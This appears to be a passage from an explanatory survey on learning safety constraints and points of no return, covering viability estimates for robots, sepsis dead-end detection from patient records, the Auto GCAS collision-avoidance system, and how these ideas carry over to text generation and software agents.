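Replaying a state shows whether one policy can recover from it. To learn the whole kernel, a robot has to find out which actions in each state keep it viable. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the number of viable actions in each state, which is zero outside the kernel.

Their toy example is a spacecraft that hovers at one of four heights. At each step it can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths, and gravity is stronger near the ground. At the second-lowest height, only one of the three actions lets it avoid ever crashing. At the lowest, every action leads to a crash.

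The spacecraft can learn this without knowing the law of gravity. After each action it updates its estimates by a simple rule:

- If the action caused a crash, its value is 0.
- Otherwise, its value is the estimated number of viable actions in the state it led to.

An action counts as viable if its value is above zero. Once the spacecraft has tried all three actions at the lowest height and crashed each time, the number of viable actions there is zero. Any action that leads down to this height then also gets the value zero. This is the same kernel iteration as for the canoeist's river, except that the learner discovers each deletion by trial.

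Heim and colleagues used a Gaussian process for continuous heights and thrusts. This statistical method estimates the value of an untried action from similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The learner picks the action with the most uncertain value among those that are probably safe. After 250 attempts it had an almost correct map of the viable actions. It crashed in 8 per cent of them, or about 20 times. A simulated running leg also failed in 8 per cent of 500 attempts.

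Most of the leg's failures occurred along an edge where the number of viable actions dropped abruptly. Elsewhere the number shrank gradually towards the border, so the learner could infer where it would reach zero without crossing the border. The method does not guarantee that the learner will avoid failure during learning, and Heim and colleagues recommend it for systems where failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots.

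A learner can learn with fewer crashes if it only has to protect one policy. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) proved that a safety constraint needs to exclude only the unviable actions that this policy would otherwise choose, as long as it permits the best viable alternative. On a similar spacecraft, their learner crashed four times in 196 steps. Its final map missed 43 per cent of the viable actions, yet its choices differed from the best ones by only 2 per cent of the thrust range on average. However, a new policy may go where the map is wrong.

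#### Rewarding a choice of actions

*Viability of Future Actions* found that a common training method steers robots towards states with many viable actions, even though nobody has counted them. *Entropy regularization* adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random:

score = reward + α × entropy

A policy limited to n actions has the most entropy, ln n, when it chooses among them with equal probability. A policy that takes only viable actions can therefore get an entropy bonus of up to 1.39α in a state with four of them, 1.10α with three, and nothing with one. Since the score includes future bonuses, the policy also tends to avoid paths to states with few viable actions.

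In a small grid world with a cliff, a higher α produced a longer path further from the edge. A simulated pendulum received a reward for leaning towards an angle of 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold. With a higher α, it settled closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances, although it had trained without any. These robustness results are experimental and have no general proof.

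The bonus can also cause problems. As α rises, a fixed penalty for failure eventually becomes too small, because the policy gains more from randomness than it loses by falling off the cliff. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot, some policies trained with a high α stood still, which was robust but did not move the robot forward.

#### Practising inside a learned model

A robot could avoid most crashes if it practised in a model of its surroundings, but it has to know where the model is wrong. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* deals with this in a repeated cycle:

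1. Train several networks to predict the effect of each action. Where they disagree, the prediction is unreliable.
2. Inside this model, train a safety filter to avoid both failures and unreliable predictions.
3. Let the filtered policy act in the actual environment, add the new data and start again.

The kernel covers a finite period because no policy can rule out failure forever when random disturbances are unlimited. The training settings correspond to an average horizon of 100 steps.

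The method was tested on two simulated systems, with ten training runs on each. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while moving quickly to a point near the end of its track. The cart failed at most once per training run. The second was a walking robot with 17 numbers describing its state and six describing each action, far too many for a grid. Its torso had to stay below a certain height, and after too strong a jump, the robot could no longer avoid exceeding that limit, even though it had not yet done so. On both systems, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with.

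These counts leave out the initial data the method needs to build its first filter. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data and the walker 4 million, all collected without safety constraints. The other methods got the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but the totals do not show how often a robot would fail if it started with no data.

### Dead ends in sepsis treatment

In medicine, even one avoidable failure can be unacceptable, so researchers work from the records of past patients. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die regardless of later treatment, which corresponds to a doomed state in viability theory. They aimed to identify treatments to avoid, which requires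 less knowledge than finding the best treatment.

They estimate a value Q_D(s, a) for each treatment a in state s:

Q_D(s, a) = average of [r + max over a′ of Q_D(s′, a′)]

Here r is −1 if the patient dies at this step and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the next treatment. The second term disappears if the patient dies or recovers. If the values are exact, −Q_D is the patient's chance of dying after this treatment, given the best possible later care. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end for 30 per cent of patients, and 10 per cent of the others die even with the best care. Then −Q_D is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. In a dead end, −Q_D is 1 for every treatment.

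One neural network learns Q_D and a second learns the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, the exact chance of recovery is 1 + Q_D, so the second network is a check on the first.

The data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour blocks. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Fatemi and colleagues red-flagged a state if the median of its 25 values indicated at least a 25 per cent chance of death and the second network's output was consistent with that.

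Among patients kept out of training, 32.6 per cent of those who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. A day before death, the method rated more than 12 per cent of the treatments as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, which might give doctors an early warning.

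A red flag is a much weaker condition than a dead end. A dead end requires even the best treatment to be hopeless, while a red flag requires an estimated risk of only 25 per cent for the median treatment. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because the estimate for the best treatment is especially prone to error. The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 deaths, so the percentages above imply that about 13 of some 105 patients with long-lasting red flags, or about one in eight, survived and so had not been in a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends or using them to withhold treatment.

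#### What records cannot show

Even a perfect record shows only what happened after the treatment each patient received. To learn what another treatment would have done, the network has to compare patients who seem alike, but they may differ in ways that influenced the doctor's choice. In this invented example, a drug helps both mild and severe cases, but doctors give it mostly to severe ones.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
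|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| All cases | 41 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The network can compare equally sick patients if the record shows which cases are severe. But if doctors judged severity by something nobody wrote down, the network will wrongly learn that a helpful drug doubles the risk of death. Doctors sharply increased both fluids and vasopressors around the time of the first flag, so this problem could affect the study's ratings of treatments.

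The records also cannot show whether a treatment missing from them would work. A network's estimate of a dose's effect is only a guess if no similar patient received that dose. The 25 options leave out antibiotics and surgery, so a state that is hopeless under all 25 might still be treatable.

A third difficulty is the definition of death. Fatemi and colleagues defined it as the last entry in the record of each patient who died, which may precede the actual death by hours or days. Some of these records end because the patient asked to stop treatment or because staff disconnected life support. A network trained on these records may learn that such deaths were unavoidable, even though they followed from a decision to stop. Fatemi and colleagues also cite a doctor's note about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation of a dead end, but such a note records the doctor's prognosis,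 not what further treatment would have done.

Chance also makes survival a noisy measure of treatment quality. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. In its tests on intensive-care data, policies trained only on survival did worse than those also trained on signs that the patient was stabilising.

#### Earlier warnings

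*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) introduces DistDeD, a method designed to detect dead ends sooner. DistDeD estimates the whole range of possible outcomes and averages only the worst part, such as the worst tenth. On 6,188 sepsis patients, it gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. If one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, DistDeD rates the patient who died as being at higher risk 79 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the original method.

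The focus on the worst outcomes probably explains DistDeD's earlier warnings better than it explains its higher accuracy. Each stay ends in either death or survival, so an exact average over the worst tenth of outcomes would multiply the chance of death by ten, up to a maximum of one. This raises every alarm sooner but does not change which of two patients is ranked at higher risk, except by creating ties. DistDeD also penalises high values for treatments that are rare in the data. Adding only this penalty to the original method raised its score from 66 to 77 per cent, which was most of the total gain. DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

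### Automatic pull-ups in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter that has already saved lives in regular use. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted flight path with a terrain map. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity) until the ground is no longer a danger. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time.

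A rough calculation shows how early the system has to act. Suppose a jet dives at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second. One of the 5 g roughly offsets gravity, which leaves about 39 metres per second squared to bend the path. The turning radius is then 250²/39, or about 1,600 metres, and the jet loses 800 metres of height before it levels out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 220. The system therefore has to act by a height of about 1,000 metres, nearly five seconds before impact. As in ReGuard's driving test, the relevant limit is the last point from which the filter's own fallback manoeuvre can still recover.

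Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes the rescue of a student pilot who lost consciousness during a hard turn. He was less than four seconds from impact when his F-16's automatic collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft upright, made it climb and levelled it off. The US Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The two counts probably date from different times. The laboratory also says that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. The rescue counts do not test the 98 per cent figure, because they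 leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the designers of Auto GCAS gave avoiding unnecessary interventions a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. The system must not interfere when a pilot deliberately flies low or dives at a target. By this standard, a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent, the lowest in the OpenVLA table, would be far too high. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because its designers know precisely what the aircraft can do.

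### Physical systems compared with text and software

A point of no return is easier to find when researchers know how actions change the state, can measure failure, and can replay a state.

| Setting | Effect of actions | Failure | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Known to the simulator | Measurable | Exact |
| Fighter aircraft | Known closely | Measurable | Only in a simulator |
| Patient with sepsis | Known poorly | Death is clear, its cause often is not | Impossible |
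| Text generation | Known exactly | Measurable with a formal rule or a known answer | Exact |
| Software agent in a sandbox | Mostly predictable | Measurable as far as tests go | Usually possible |
| Agent dealing with outsiders | Known poorly | Often visible only later | Impossible |

Two of these conditions are easier to meet for text than for a robot, because the effect of a token is known exactly and software can restore any prefix. Rogers and colleagues' method therefore applies directly to text, and Shen and colleagues used much the same method on coding agents. *SPROUT* (2026) uses restored states to train software agents. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong and which progress it can reuse, then chooses earlier states to branch from. These states are guesses about where recovery is possible and need not mark the first mistake.

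The measure of failure carries over less well to text. A robot has either put the pot on the stove or not, but a point of no return for harmful text depends on a classifier or another judge. The guarantees of barrier functions also depend on such a judge.

Counting viable actions is also less informative for text than for robots. A robot with ten viable movements can usually tolerate some error, but a language model's ten viable next words may be synonyms that all lead to the same dead end or the same good answer. A bonus for randomness would reward the model for having ten options when it really has one. A better count would group continuations by what they make possible later.

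Most agents also lack an equivalent of the 5 g pull-up, a single manoeuvre that works from nearly every state if it starts in time. Restoring a backup comes close for an agent that works only on its own files, but an agent negotiating with a supplier has no such manoeuvre.

When nobody can restore the real situation, a learned model may be able to simulate what would have happened after a different action. *Rollback* (2026) did this for a robot that pushes curling stones across a table. In one attempt, the robot's second push brought a stone into the target area. The model simulated a different push from the same moment and the stone stopped short, which suggests that the second push decided the outcome. Such simulations are only as reliable as the model, and Zhao and colleagues found that language models missed many violations when they predicted several steps ahead.

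Companies that study only the logs of their agents' past runs have the same problem as the researchers with the sepsis records. If the logs show that runs often fail after an agent asks a person for help, asking may have caused the failures, or the agent may have asked mainly when the task was already going badly. Unlike a hospital, a company can often find out which by saving the agent's state before it asks, then continuing some copies with help and others without, though it can't do this once the agent has sent a real customer the wrong contract.
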